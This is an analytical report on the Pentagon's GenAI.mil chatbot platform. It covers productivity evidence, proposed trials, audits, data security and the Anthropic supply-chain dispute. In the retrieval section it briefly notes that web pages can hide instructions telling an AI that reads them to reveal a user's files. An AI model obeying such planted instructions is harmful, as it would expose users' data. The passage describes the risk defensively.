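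When users estimate how much time AI saves, they can easily leave out the work of checking its output. In *The Illusion of Relief*, a survey of software workers that closed in January 2026, 54.5% said AI saved them at least four hours a week, but 63.7% said it made up facts and 36.4% said repeated attempts created more reviewing. The survey did not subtract time spent reviewing from the reported savings.

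Britain's Department for Business and Trade tried to correct for some of these problems. It took part in the cross-government trial but ran its own study, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), with 1,000 licenses. About 30% of these went to randomly chosen staff rather than volunteers. Participants kept a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. About a third returned the diary.

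The evaluators then deducted all the time people spent on Copilot output they didn't use, or on tasks they did only because Copilot was available. They also watched a few people do some of the tasks with and without Copilot, to check the diaries.

| Task | Hours saved per task, from diaries | Hours saved after the deduction | Observed time with Copilot | Observed time without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
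| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 | Not observed | Not observed |
| Summarizing research or reports | 1.6 | 0.8 | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 0.5 | Not observed | Not observed |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 | Not observed | Not observed |

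The deduction barely affects drafting, because people mostly used Copilot to draft documents they had to write anyway. It eliminates the gain from image generation, because people never used many of the images or would not have made them without Copilot. The deduction may be too large, since a task that someone did only because of Copilot could still be worth doing. But it is the right one for measuring how much working time Copilot freed.

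In their diaries, people said Copilot saved them time on data analysis, but in observed tasks, those using it took longer and scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, against 2.7 for those without it. Copilot users made slides faster but less accurately. They wrote summaries more accurately and in less than a third of the time the others took. Only eleven people took part in these sessions, so one unusually skilled person could have changed a result. The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, though it had collected little data on this. Colleagues without licenses had not noticed the pilot's participants getting more done.

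### Randomized trials

*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) describes a trial that compared public employees randomly assigned to work with or without AI on two tasks. On a task that required reading documents, the AI group finished 34% faster, and human graders scored its answers 17% higher. On a data task, the AI group scored 12% lower and was not significantly faster.

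Both results match the pattern in the British department's observed sessions. They are encouraging for GenAI.mil, because most of the uses its personnel describe involve reading and writing documents. They also suggest an office should test each kind of task separately, since an average of the two results would have hidden both the benefit and the harm.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied what people do with Copilot in their ordinary jobs, which short experiments can't show. Of 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, a randomly chosen half received Copilot licenses and could use them as they liked for six months. Microsoft, which sells Copilot and employs most of the researchers, recorded the workers' activity in its programs, so the data didn't rely on workers' memories or estimates.

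Workers who were offered Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, or about 16 minutes per working day. That average includes people who hardly touched it. For those who used Copilot in at least half the weeks because they had received a license, the researchers estimated a saving of 3.6 hours, or 31% of the time an average worker had spent on email. The link between the two figures is roughly:

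average effect of a license = effect on regular users × extra share who became regular users

Since 1.3 is about 36% of 3.6, about 36% of workers became regular users because of the license. This calculation attributes all the time saved to regular users, so 3.6 hours is somewhat too high if occasional users also saved a little.

Copilot did not change the time people spent in meetings. Regular users may have finished documents 5% to 25% faster, but the number they wrote did not increase significantly. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), another account of the same experiment, does report modestly more Word documents. It also suggests that people may hold more meetings if AI makes them more effective. Neither analysis clearly measures how much useful work people completed, so the trial is good evidence of time saved on email but not of higher productivity.

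In the trial, more than 90% of workers with a license used Copilot at least once in six months, but only about 37% used it in a typical week toward the end. At that ratio, 2 million cumulative users of GenAI.mil would mean about 800,000 weekly users. Today's tools are better, so people may return to them more often, but the ratio adds to the doubt about Cameron Stanley's figure of 2 million weekly users.

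A worker's employer predicted Copilot use better than anything else the researchers could measure. Every firm had volunteered for the trial, but workers used Copilot in an average of 6% of weeks at the lowest-use firm and 75% at the highest. Dillon and colleagues could not explain the difference, but suggest that training and management may have contributed. An average for the whole Defense Department could hide differences just as large among its commands.

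### More activity without as much more output

The department's published figures for GenAI.mil cover prompts, documents uploaded and agents built. These are all activity, meaning what people do with a tool, which also includes writing drafts. Output is the finished work that other people can use, which for the department would include contracts awarded and reports that Congress accepts.

Software offers the clearest measured case of the difference, because programmers' systems record each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted three successive kinds of tool made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes to a program).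 They worked on 50% more projects but produced only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that go to users.

Comparing the 180% increase in commits with the 30% increase in releases slightly exaggerates the gap. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate the newest tools' effect on releases because those tools, which work on their own until a task is done, cannot release software directly. Without them, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than 30%. The number of new apps in the main app stores also rose, but people's total use of new apps did not.

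The researchers' explanation is that people still have to review, test and release what AI writes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This number measures how easily more of one can make up for less of the other, and 0.25 means not easily at all. Suppose a document needs drafting (D) and review (R), with equal weight on each. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives:

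output = (½ × D⁻³ + ½ × R⁻³)^(−1/3)

If drafting (D) and review both start at 1, so does output. Doubling D raises output by only 21%. Multiplying D by ten raises it by 26%, and further increases add almost nothing because review limits output. The equal weights are only for illustration, and Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not carry over from software to other work. But a report to Congress also has to be reviewed and signed, so review could easily limit output there too.

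Output can also lag because people spend the time they save on something else. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots are likely to affect, including office clerks, accountants and lawyers, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, they detected no difference in how pay and hours had changed between workers who had adopted chatbots and similar workers who had not, and the data ruled out average effects above 2%. Among chatbot users, 85% said they had spent the time they saved on other job tasks.

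Chatbots may still be useful despite these results, since a clerk who uses a saved hour to answer more letters gets more done in the same hours for the same pay. In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put the average time saving at 3%, a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. A gain that size might well not affect pay. It would be even less visible in the pay of service members, which depends mainly on rank and years of service.

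The Danish survey also suggests that James Mazol's estimate of half a million near-daily users is realistic. In workplaces that encouraged chatbots, supplied one and offered training, 28% of workers used them daily, compared with about 7% where employers did none of these. Mazol's figure is about 17% of the department's 3 million people, many of whom don't work at a desk. Workers whose employers encouraged chatbots also reported larger benefits, so people told to use a tool may still benefit from it. But Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on pay or hours even in the most supportive workplaces.

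### Whether results from older models still apply

Many of these results would probably be higher with today's models. The two British evaluations, the Copilot trial and the Danish survey collected their data on AI use before the end of 2024, and Pennsylvania's pilot ended in March 2025. GenAI.mil's versions of ChatGPT and Grok arrived more than a year after that, and its Gemini models are newer too. Pennsylvania's participants complained about invented links and garbled text from PDF files, and their results don't cover "deep research", which GenAI.mil now offers.

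The GitHub study is the best evidence of how much newer tools matter. The earliest tools, which completed code as a programmer typed, raised commits by about 40% and releases by 10%. Adding assistants that write and edit code alongside the programmer brought the increases to about 140% and 30%. The increase in releases grew roughly in proportion to the increase in commits, but remained much smaller.

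The older office results are most likely to be out of date for data analysis. Copilot did poorly in Excel in 2024, but that is weak evidence about a current model that can write and run code to do the same calculation. The gains in drafting may have grown less, since the older models were already good at it and a person still has to check the facts. For programmers, METR's newer estimates could not reliably establish how large the gains now are.

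### A trial the department could run

Everyone in the department already has access to GenAI.mil, so the department can't withhold it from some units to form a comparison group. It could instead use a lottery to decide who first gets help that is still scarce, such as Google's training course and visits from the GenAI.mil Task Force. This would create a fair comparison with almost no downside, because the others would have had to wait anyway.

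Contracting offices would be a good place to start. The brigade at Fort Hood already has agents that draft and review work statements, and other offices do similar work. The department could take 128 offices and choose half by lot to get the agents in January, along with training and a visit from specialists. The other half would get the same help in July, so the department could compare offices with and without it for the first six months.

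A common rule of thumb for the number of offices needed in each group is:

offices per group = 16 × (spread between offices ÷ smallest effect worth detecting)²

If the change in offices' output typically varies by 20 percentage points and the department wants to detect a gain of 10 points, it needs 16 × 2² = 64 offices in each group. To detect a gain of 5 points, it would need 256 per group. The department could reduce the number of offices needed by using each office's past records to account for differences from before the trial.

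A Pentagon trial should count finished work from existing records, such as the number of work statements that reach bidders and the days each one takes. Staff would log their hours on a sample of documents, including the time spent checking them. Reviewers who don't know which group an office belongs to would compare the documents with their sources and count the errors. The department could also track how many contracts later need correcting, since a dispute a year later can cancel out the time saved in drafting.

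The second group might copy the agents early, because any office can reuse the Fort Hood instructions. That would make the measured difference too small. The department could use usage records to see how often this happened and adjust for it as Dillon and colleagues did. Since both groups would have GenAI.mil, the trial would measure the value of the agents and training, not of the site as a whole.

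A shorter experiment could test the basic chatbot. *Investigating the productivity impact of Generative AI in the public sector*, the registered plan for an Australian trial, gives each public servant four fictional tasks, with AI assistance on two chosen at random. Public servants from outside the trial grade the answers. Because each person works both with and without AI, differences in skill between people largely cancel out. The plan limits each task to 30 minutes, so the trial is better at detecting changes in quality than time savings on long jobs.

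The department could run the same kind of test on a few hundred volunteers within weeks, using invented personnel policies and unit reports. The test would show whether GenAI.mil helps someone write a better memorandum, but only the trial in contracting offices could show whether more contracts get finished. If drafting there became much faster but contracts still took as long, the department would know to look for the delay in review and approval.

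## Audits, errors and data security

No independent reviewer appears to have published an audit of GenAI.mil. The Defense Department's inspector general has begun evaluating the department's AI work, but only to follow up on older reports. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) surveyed the department's AI projects before the site opened. The closest completed audit is of similar chatbots at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), where inspectors found that officials could not trace errors to the tools. Critics have warned of leaks and false answers on GenAI.mil, but there is no publicly documented breach.

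### The inspector general's follow-up

The department's inspector general, who investigates it independently of its managers, announced the evaluation on 29 June 2026. According to the memo, the DoW Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), the evaluation is limited to finding out what has happened to the open recommendations from five earlier reports.

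| Date of report | Subject | Classified? |
|---|---|---|
| 21 August 2023 | Intelligence agencies' use of human language technology | Yes |
| 14 November 2024 | How CDAO governs and acquires AI | No |
| 25 September 2025 | Quantum technologies | No |
| 8 January 2026 | Quantum technologies | No |
| 10 February 2026 | Use of Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | Yes |

GenAI.mil does not appear in the memo, and none of the five reports is about it. The evaluators will work partly in the research and engineering office, which runs the site, and may revise their objective as they go. But they would have to widen it considerably to test whether the site's answers are accurate or its prompts are safe.

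The 2024 report is the most closely related to GenAI.mil. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2024) made a two-part recommendation to CDAO. One part was already closed, meaning the evaluators had verified that CDAO had done what it promised. CDAO had agreed to the other part but not finished it. The evaluators had looked only at CDAO's strategy and policy, and the office said in its summary of the report that it would consider a later evaluation of how CDAO acquires and develops AI products. GenAI.mil would be an obvious subject for that evaluation.

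The inspector general sometimes examines a single use of AI. In September 2025, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) began evaluating AI that helps screen recruits' medical histories. It doesn't appear to have announced a similar evaluation of GenAI.mil. In August, the follow-up project's web page still contained only the DoW Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2026), and no findings seem to have appeared since.

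### GAO's reviews of the department's AI

GAO's latest review, *Artificial Intelligence*, was published on 14 October 2026 and concerns "Responsible AI", the department's name for its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. GAO surveyed ten military services, agencies and commands about one AI project each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), the survey closed on 14 August 2025, almost four months before GenAI.mil opened, so the site can't have been one of the ten projects.

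Three of the ten respondents didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's output after deployment. Four said their offices had not identified operational risks. GAO warned against generalizing from such a small sample. Some of the projects were also very different from an office chatbot. They included weapons for target recognition, according to Eisner (2026) in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

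GAO's findings about CDAO are more relevant because CDAO runs GenAI.mil. Its Responsible AI Division is supposed to build trust through testing and monitoring, but it had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026). By then GenAI.mil had 1.1 million users. CDAO officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the office's restructuring (Bot Mutiny, *Pentagon Responsible AI*, 2026). By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were still incomplete.

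The department's council on Responsible AI also stopped meeting from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. The council still has no charter. GAO recommended that CDAO write one and address the division's staffing, and the department agreed to both.

The division with the clearest duty to check AI systems was very small when the department was adding users fastest. Other CDAO staff or the suppliers may still have tested GenAI.mil.

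In the survey, an Air Force respondent complained that suppliers were not transparent about the data or algorithms in their proprietary models. That problem probably applies to GenAI.mil too, because all its models are commercial. Tyler Saltsman, an Army veteran who founded the military AI company EdgeRunner AI, made the same complaint about most commercial systems to DefenseScoop in December 2025. Unlike the Air Force respondent, he has a commercial interest in making it, because he sells an alternative.

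Outsiders also have little basic information about the department's AI. For a July 2025 report on generative AI, GAO selected twelve agencies and could review lists of AI uses from all but the Defense Department, which doesn't have to submit one. CDAO officials later told GAO that the department had reported 378 AI uses as of February 2026, and that the real number was probably higher.

GAO also studied 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including the Defense Department, for its 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*. It recommended that all four require officials to collect lessons from such purchases systematically, and GAO reports that they agreed. GenAI.mil could supply useful lessons, such as which contract terms give the government control over the prompts a supplier stores.

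### The audit at Veterans Affairs

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) covers two general-purpose chatbots, VA GPT, which VA built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Staff may enter patient information into both. Inspectors worked from 14 October 2025 to 5 February 2026, with a break of more than three weeks for a government shutdown, and published the results on 11 June.

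Inspectors found that VA could not measure how widely clinicians used the chatbots for patient care. The best indications came from the department's online forums. One forum, about VA GPT, had 10,997 active users in 90 days. Inspectors counted 135 prompts in a prompt-sharing application, of which 79 were clinical, most of them for drafting medical notes.

VA was much stricter with another tool, Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to patient visits and drafts the notes. VA classed it as "high-impact", a federal label for AI that is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as health and safety. Tools with this label must be tested before use, continually monitored and overseen by humans. VA did not apply the label to the chatbots, even though staff were using them for much the same job.

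VA also had no good way to find errors caused by AI. Its hospitals report mistakes and near misses through a system they share with the Defense Health Agency, which runs military hospitals. The system receives about 180,000 reports a year. Inspectors searched it for mentions of AI and found none. They did not rule out AI errors, because the system had no category for AI and VA did not mark records that AI had helped write. If a chatbot put the wrong dose in a note, staff might report a medication error without knowing that a chatbot was involved.

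The inspectors identified a risk to patients, not a case of harm, and they didn't measure how often VA's chatbots were wrong. Instead they cited an outside study of AI-written clinical notes, with a hallucination rate of 1.5%. The study's reviewers judged 44% of those hallucinations to be major, meaning that they could have affected diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. If the rate is per sentence, about one sentence in 150 contained a major hallucination. For a note of 40 sentences, the chance of at least one would be:

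1 − (1 − 0.015 × 0.44)⁴⁰ ≈ 23%

This assumes that errors occur independently. In practice they probably cluster in the harder notes, so fewer notes would be affected, and a careful clinician would catch some errors. Even so, a low error rate per sentence can be a problem in a long document.

VA accepted two of the three recommendations outright and one in principle. It plans to issue rules for clinical use of the chatbots by April 2027, and it is working with the Defense Health Agency to add AI to the shared reporting system. The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and other evidence for the audit, then checked its output against the originals.

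### What carries over to GenAI.mil

The clinical risks apply least to GenAI.mil, because it is mainly for office work and the Marine Corps still bars health information from it. An invented detail in an award nomination is embarrassing but unlikely to injure anyone. The study's error rate doesn't apply either, because error rates depend on the model, the prompt and the kind of document.

The management findings are more useful because both departments gave a large workforce a general-purpose chatbot and left most of the checking to the user. A VA official told inspectors that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". Hegseth's AI strategy has much the same priorities, since it treats moving too slowly as the greater risk.

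Emil Michael compared GenAI.mil to a web browser. VA leaders made a similar comparison when they told the inspectors that their chatbots were like search engines. The inspectors called that comparison "flawed" because a chatbot writes new text from its sources instead of only finding pages, as a search engine does.

Michael's best argument was that the stakes were low. According to DefenseScoop, he said he was talking about "the average employee" and not about troops in Central Command, which directs US operations in the Middle East. His argument is reasonable for job descriptions and travel forms, but VA made the mistake of judging its chatbots by their intended use when staff were already using them for clinical notes. Within days of GenAI.mil's launch, service members were asking whether they should use it for rifle-range risk assessments, and Stanley has told Congress about agents that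 give guidance on the law of armed conflict. The department could instead set its rules by task. A risk assessment should have a named person who checks every line, but a quick read may be enough for a draft award nomination.

Michael also said that GenAI.mil had guardrails, but he didn't describe them. Guardrails can mean software that blocks certain requests, or written rules about what people may enter. Neither would catch a plausible but false statement in the answer to a permitted question.

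Checking a random sample of answers would show how common such errors are. A statistical rule of thumb applies when reviewers find no serious errors at all:

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of answers checked

If reviewers checked 300 answers and found no serious errors, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors was below 1%. But GenAI.mil received up to 3 million prompts a week in the spring, so a 1% rate would mean up to 30,000 seriously wrong answers a week. Checking 3,000 answers and again finding no serious errors would lower the limit to 0.1%. At ten minutes per answer, that would take 500 hours, which the department could easily staff.

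In May 2026, the department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies to propose an "evaluation harness", which is software for running the same tests on different models, along with benchmarks defined by the government (Jamison, 2026, *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*). GenAI.mil had already been open for five months, which gives some support to critics who, according to DefenseScoop, had complained of a seeming lack of rigorous evaluation before the rollout. The department may have run tests that it didn't publish. It spent months on security testing before adding ChatGPT, but security tests don't measure accuracy.

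### Whether web sources help or hurt

CDAO said at the launch that checking Gemini's answers against Google Search made them reliable. But a defense official who knew the department's earlier chatbots told DefenseScoop that Gemini appeared to draw by default on a stored collection of web pages, which the official called "catastrophic for accuracy in any context". Users could turn the feature off, but the official thought most wouldn't know to look for the setting or understand why it mattered.

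The official preferred the method used by the department's older tools, in which users choose the documents the chatbot searches. This works well when a known set of documents can answer the question. For example, a clerk might ask for the current travel allowance in San Diego. A chatbot that finds a stored copy of last year's page may give the old rate and cite an official-looking source for it. It is much more likely to answer correctly if the clerk's office has loaded the current rates.

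Even with web sources turned off, a model still relies on web content, because developers train these models largely on text from the web. That content is older and comes without a citation. Google reportedly marks the passages that come from its collection, so a careful user can check them. In the VA audit, inspectors noted that the knowledge of VA's chatbots was out of date because neither could search the web at the time. VA has since turned on web search in Copilot Chat.

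Both "catastrophic in any context" and CDAO's claim of reliability are therefore too strong. Web sources probably help with recent events and general facts, and hurt when an answer has to come from one particular regulation. The integration of GAMECHANGER's policy documents should reduce that problem. The department could settle much of the dispute by asking Gemini a few hundred policy questions, each with and without web sources, and comparing the answers with the regulations in force.

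A Google representative told DefenseScoop that GenAI.mil uses "multimodal" retrieval, which can search images as well as text, and pointed to a document about how the company curates the collection. The representative did not answer specific questions. Curation matters for security as well as accuracy, because a web page can contain hidden instructions for any AI system that reads it, such as to reveal the user's files. Good curation would keep out many such pages, though probably not all.

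### Sensitive details in prompts

Chatbots give better answers when users provide more background, so users have a reason to share too much. Saltsman said users naturally paste in planning details, internal emails and descriptions of tactics, even on a military site.

A unit's leave calendar, a fuel order and a request for cold-weather clothing could together reveal when and where the unit is going, even if each is harmless alone. By August 2026, users had processed about 11 million documents on GenAI.mil, so an intruder who got into its stored data could find many such combinations.

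In *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026), an essay for the website Foreign Policy In Focus, Michael Aaron Cody argues more broadly that convenience weakens security habits. He cites research in which people often disclosed more to conversational software than to other people or to questionnaires. More tools also give an enemy more accounts and software connections to attack. Cody doubts that training can solve the problem, because no one can predict how people will behave over millions of interactions.

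Cody's other example is weaker. He recalls that players of the video game War Thunder have repeatedly posted restricted military documents on its public forums to win arguments about weapons. Someone equally careless on GenAI.mil would put the document into a system the department controls, which is bad if the document is classified but much less bad than publishing it.

Officials mainly answer such worries by pointing to the site's Impact Level 5 (IL5) approval for sensitive unclassified data. The approval covers how a supplier hosts and protects the data, including who can administer the servers, how the supplier keeps government data apart from other customers' data, and how it encrypts and monitors the system. This substantially addresses the fear that outsiders will read the prompts, and it makes GenAI.mil safer for work documents than a public chatbot. Some personnel had been using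 public chatbots for the same tasks, and one official worried that they had already leaked data that way. If GenAI.mil replaced much of that use, it may have reduced the total risk even though it gathers more material in one place.

IL5 approval protects less well against misuse from inside the system. An intruder with a stolen account would see whatever that user can see, including saved chats. Someone who sends five prompts every working day would accumulate about 650 in six months. Deleting chats after 90 days would roughly halve the number exposed, but would also erase work people may want to keep. IL5 approval also doesn't permit users to enter secret information, and the system can't always detect it when they do.

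Several service members and officials told DefenseScoop in December that they didn't know where their prompts went, who could see them or whether the suppliers would use them to improve their commercial models. The research and engineering office didn't answer the outlet's detailed questions before publication. CDAO's launch release didn't cover whether prompts would be logged, retained or used for training.

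GenAI.mil keeps users' chat histories, so it stores at least some prompts. Officials have published totals for prompts and agent sessions, so someone logs those as well. The department's computers also display a standard notice that the government may monitor their use, which suggests that the department can read what people type. It is much less clear how long the site keeps prompts after a user deletes them, and which of the suppliers' employees can see them.

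Suppliers of business chatbots commonly promise not to train their models on customers' data. Such a promise would address the serious risk that a model might learn a sensitive detail from one customer and repeat it to another, but it would not determine how long the supplier stores prompts. Investigators also need logs to find out what an intruder took or how a false statement got into a document. The safest policy would probably be to keep logs for a fixed period, tell users how long it is, and let few people read them.

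### Incidents so far

There appears to be no public record of a data breach on GenAI.mil, or of an injury or wrong decision traced to one of its answers. Cody, one of the platform's harshest critics, acknowledged in September that there had not yet been a catastrophic breach.

This is mildly reassuring about large leaks, which often become public eventually. But an intruder can go unnoticed for months, and the Pentagon might keep a breach secret even after discovering it. It is much less reassuring about false answers. VA inspectors found no mention of AI in a very large number of safety reports, even though thousands of people at the VA were discussing its chatbots online. This was probably partly because the reporting form had no place for AI. The planned change to that form would also let military hospitals record errors involving AI. The Pentagon has not announced anything similar for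 the office documents that people write on GenAI.mil.

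## Suppliers, secret networks and calls to slow AI

Anthropic's Claude is not on GenAI.mil because the company would not let the department use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the department could label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but neither ruling requires the department to put Claude on the site. The department now wants the most capable models on its secret networks too, where an error can kill people. Cameron Stanley has warned that the department may run short of computing power, but he opposes slowing AI development.

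### The suppliers and their terms

In the summer of 2025, CDAO signed contracts of up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Anthropic's was a two-year agreement to "integrate and optimize AI capabilities" across the department, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department may spend much less than these maximums, which total about $11 a month over two years for each of its 3 million people. It isn't clear how much of GenAI.mil these contracts pay for.

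In his January 2026 AI strategy, Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Google, OpenAI and Starshield AI, which supplies Grok, have presumably accepted such a clause, though their contracts may contain other conditions.

A department official told Vincent that the department wants to avoid "AI vendor lock", which means relying so heavily on one supplier that leaving becomes impractical. Offering three products helps, but users built their first hundred thousand agents in Google's Agent Designer, and those agents would need rebuilding if Google left. That should be manageable for simple agents, because users describe them in plain language and could paste the same instructions into another product.

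### How talks about GenAI.mil became a dispute

Claude was kept off GenAI.mil despite having security clearance. According to the California court's order, defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in June 2025 the department cleared it at IL5, the same level as the products now on the site. The department also gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms for military users banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

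In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon said Anthropic would have to drop every restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions. The two sides had still not agreed on terms when officials said at the December launch that Claude would soon join the site.

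From 4 December to 4 March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs.

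Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then told defense contractors to stop doing business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. He signed a formal determination on 3 March, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, as described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

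### What each side argued

Anthropic's case against autonomous weapons, as Amodei put it to Michael, was that Claude was not yet reliable enough for the job, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". For example, an agency may lawfully buy commercial records of where phones have been, and AI could turn millions of those records into an account of where particular people go. A clause that permits all lawful uses would not prevent this unless the law did.

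*AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, is a clear statement of the department's case. In the institute's view, decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and a supplier that can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. Michael also cited an incident in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record link the incident to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the executive's question raised doubts about whether Anthropic might "cause their software to stop working". Anthropic suggested that the incident was a misunderstanding.

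Anthropic could not switch Claude off during an operation. If it could have, commanders could not have relied on Claude in their plans. The restrictions existed only in the contract, and the company could neither see how the department used Claude nor block a use it disliked. It had more power over future versions, which it could train to behave differently or decline to supply.

The department could have dealt with that risk by buying from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. Anthropic went to court over the label and the bans that came with it, but doesn't dispute the department's right to choose another supplier.

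### Two rulings under two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March. Section 3252 of the military code concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers manipulation by "any person", and challenges to its use go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

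| | California district court | D.C. appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | Section 3252 | 2018 supply-chain act |
| Judges | Rita Lin | Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, with Karen Henderson dissenting |
| Is Anthropic a supply-chain risk under that law? | No | Yes, whatever its motives |
| Why did the government act? | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
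| Result | Designation set aside | Designation stands |

Lin found that the government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum by Michael, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. It relied instead on its distrust of Anthropic, which came partly from what the company had told the press. Lin also thought the government had not acted as though it feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security, and the department kept negotiating after the designation, telling the company "we are very close here".

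The appeals court majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but found that the department had excluded the company over the contract term. Katsas wrote that the definition in the 2018 act "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had argued that it had no remote switch, but Katsas replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior every time it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using models "trapped in amber".

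That reasoning would apply to every supplier on GenAI.mil, since Google and OpenAI also shape each new model. Rao's remark at the May hearing, "This is a fundamental black box", quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, fits their products equally well. Anthropic differed because it refused Hegseth's terms, and Henderson's dissent focused on that refusal. She read the act as covering deceptive, subversive conduct, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. She warned that, under the majority's reading, whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk the same label.

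The courts could disagree about the label because they applied different laws, and Katsas wrote that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The difference in law explains less about why the courts reached nearly opposite views of the government's motive. Part of that disagreement may come from what each court reviewed. The appeals court reviewed Claude's exclusion from the department's own systems and from its contractors' work on them, and the refused clause is a believable reason for that exclusion. Lin also reviewed Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on unrelated business, and a disagreement over one clause is a much weaker explanation for those measures.

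### What could still change

On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court does not appear to have answered the request by early December.

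Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for this forecast without a count of the similar requests the court turned down, and appeals courts turn down most such requests. But Henderson's dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling make this request stronger than average.

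A win for Anthropic would not put Claude on GenAI.mil. In her preliminary order in March, Lin (2026) wrote that the department did not have to use Anthropic's products and could lawfully move to other providers. Perez reported that her August ruling left the department the same freedom. Claude could join only if one side gave way on the two restrictions or both agreed on new wording. Until then, GenAI.mil's users have three products instead of four. The loss is small for office work such as drafting an award nomination, which has little to do with either of the forbidden uses.

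### Frontier models on secret networks

The department was relying on Claude on its secret networks. Its 180-day deadline for removing Anthropic's products ran out on 2 September. Nine days later, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the move was still under way. If the department met the October target, it finished about a month late. The delay suggests that Claude was hard to replace quickly for some work. Vincent also reported early deployments of frontier models (the most capable available at a given time) tuned for military use.

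The department announced agreements with AI companies for its classified networks on 1 May. According to Harper, James Mazol said in September that the department was going to bring frontier models to the secret network, SIPR, and the top secret one, JWICS, as well as to special access programs, which are closed even to most people with top secret clearance. Officials don't seem to have published a completion date or a count of users on those networks, and they don't break down their GenAI.mil totals by network.

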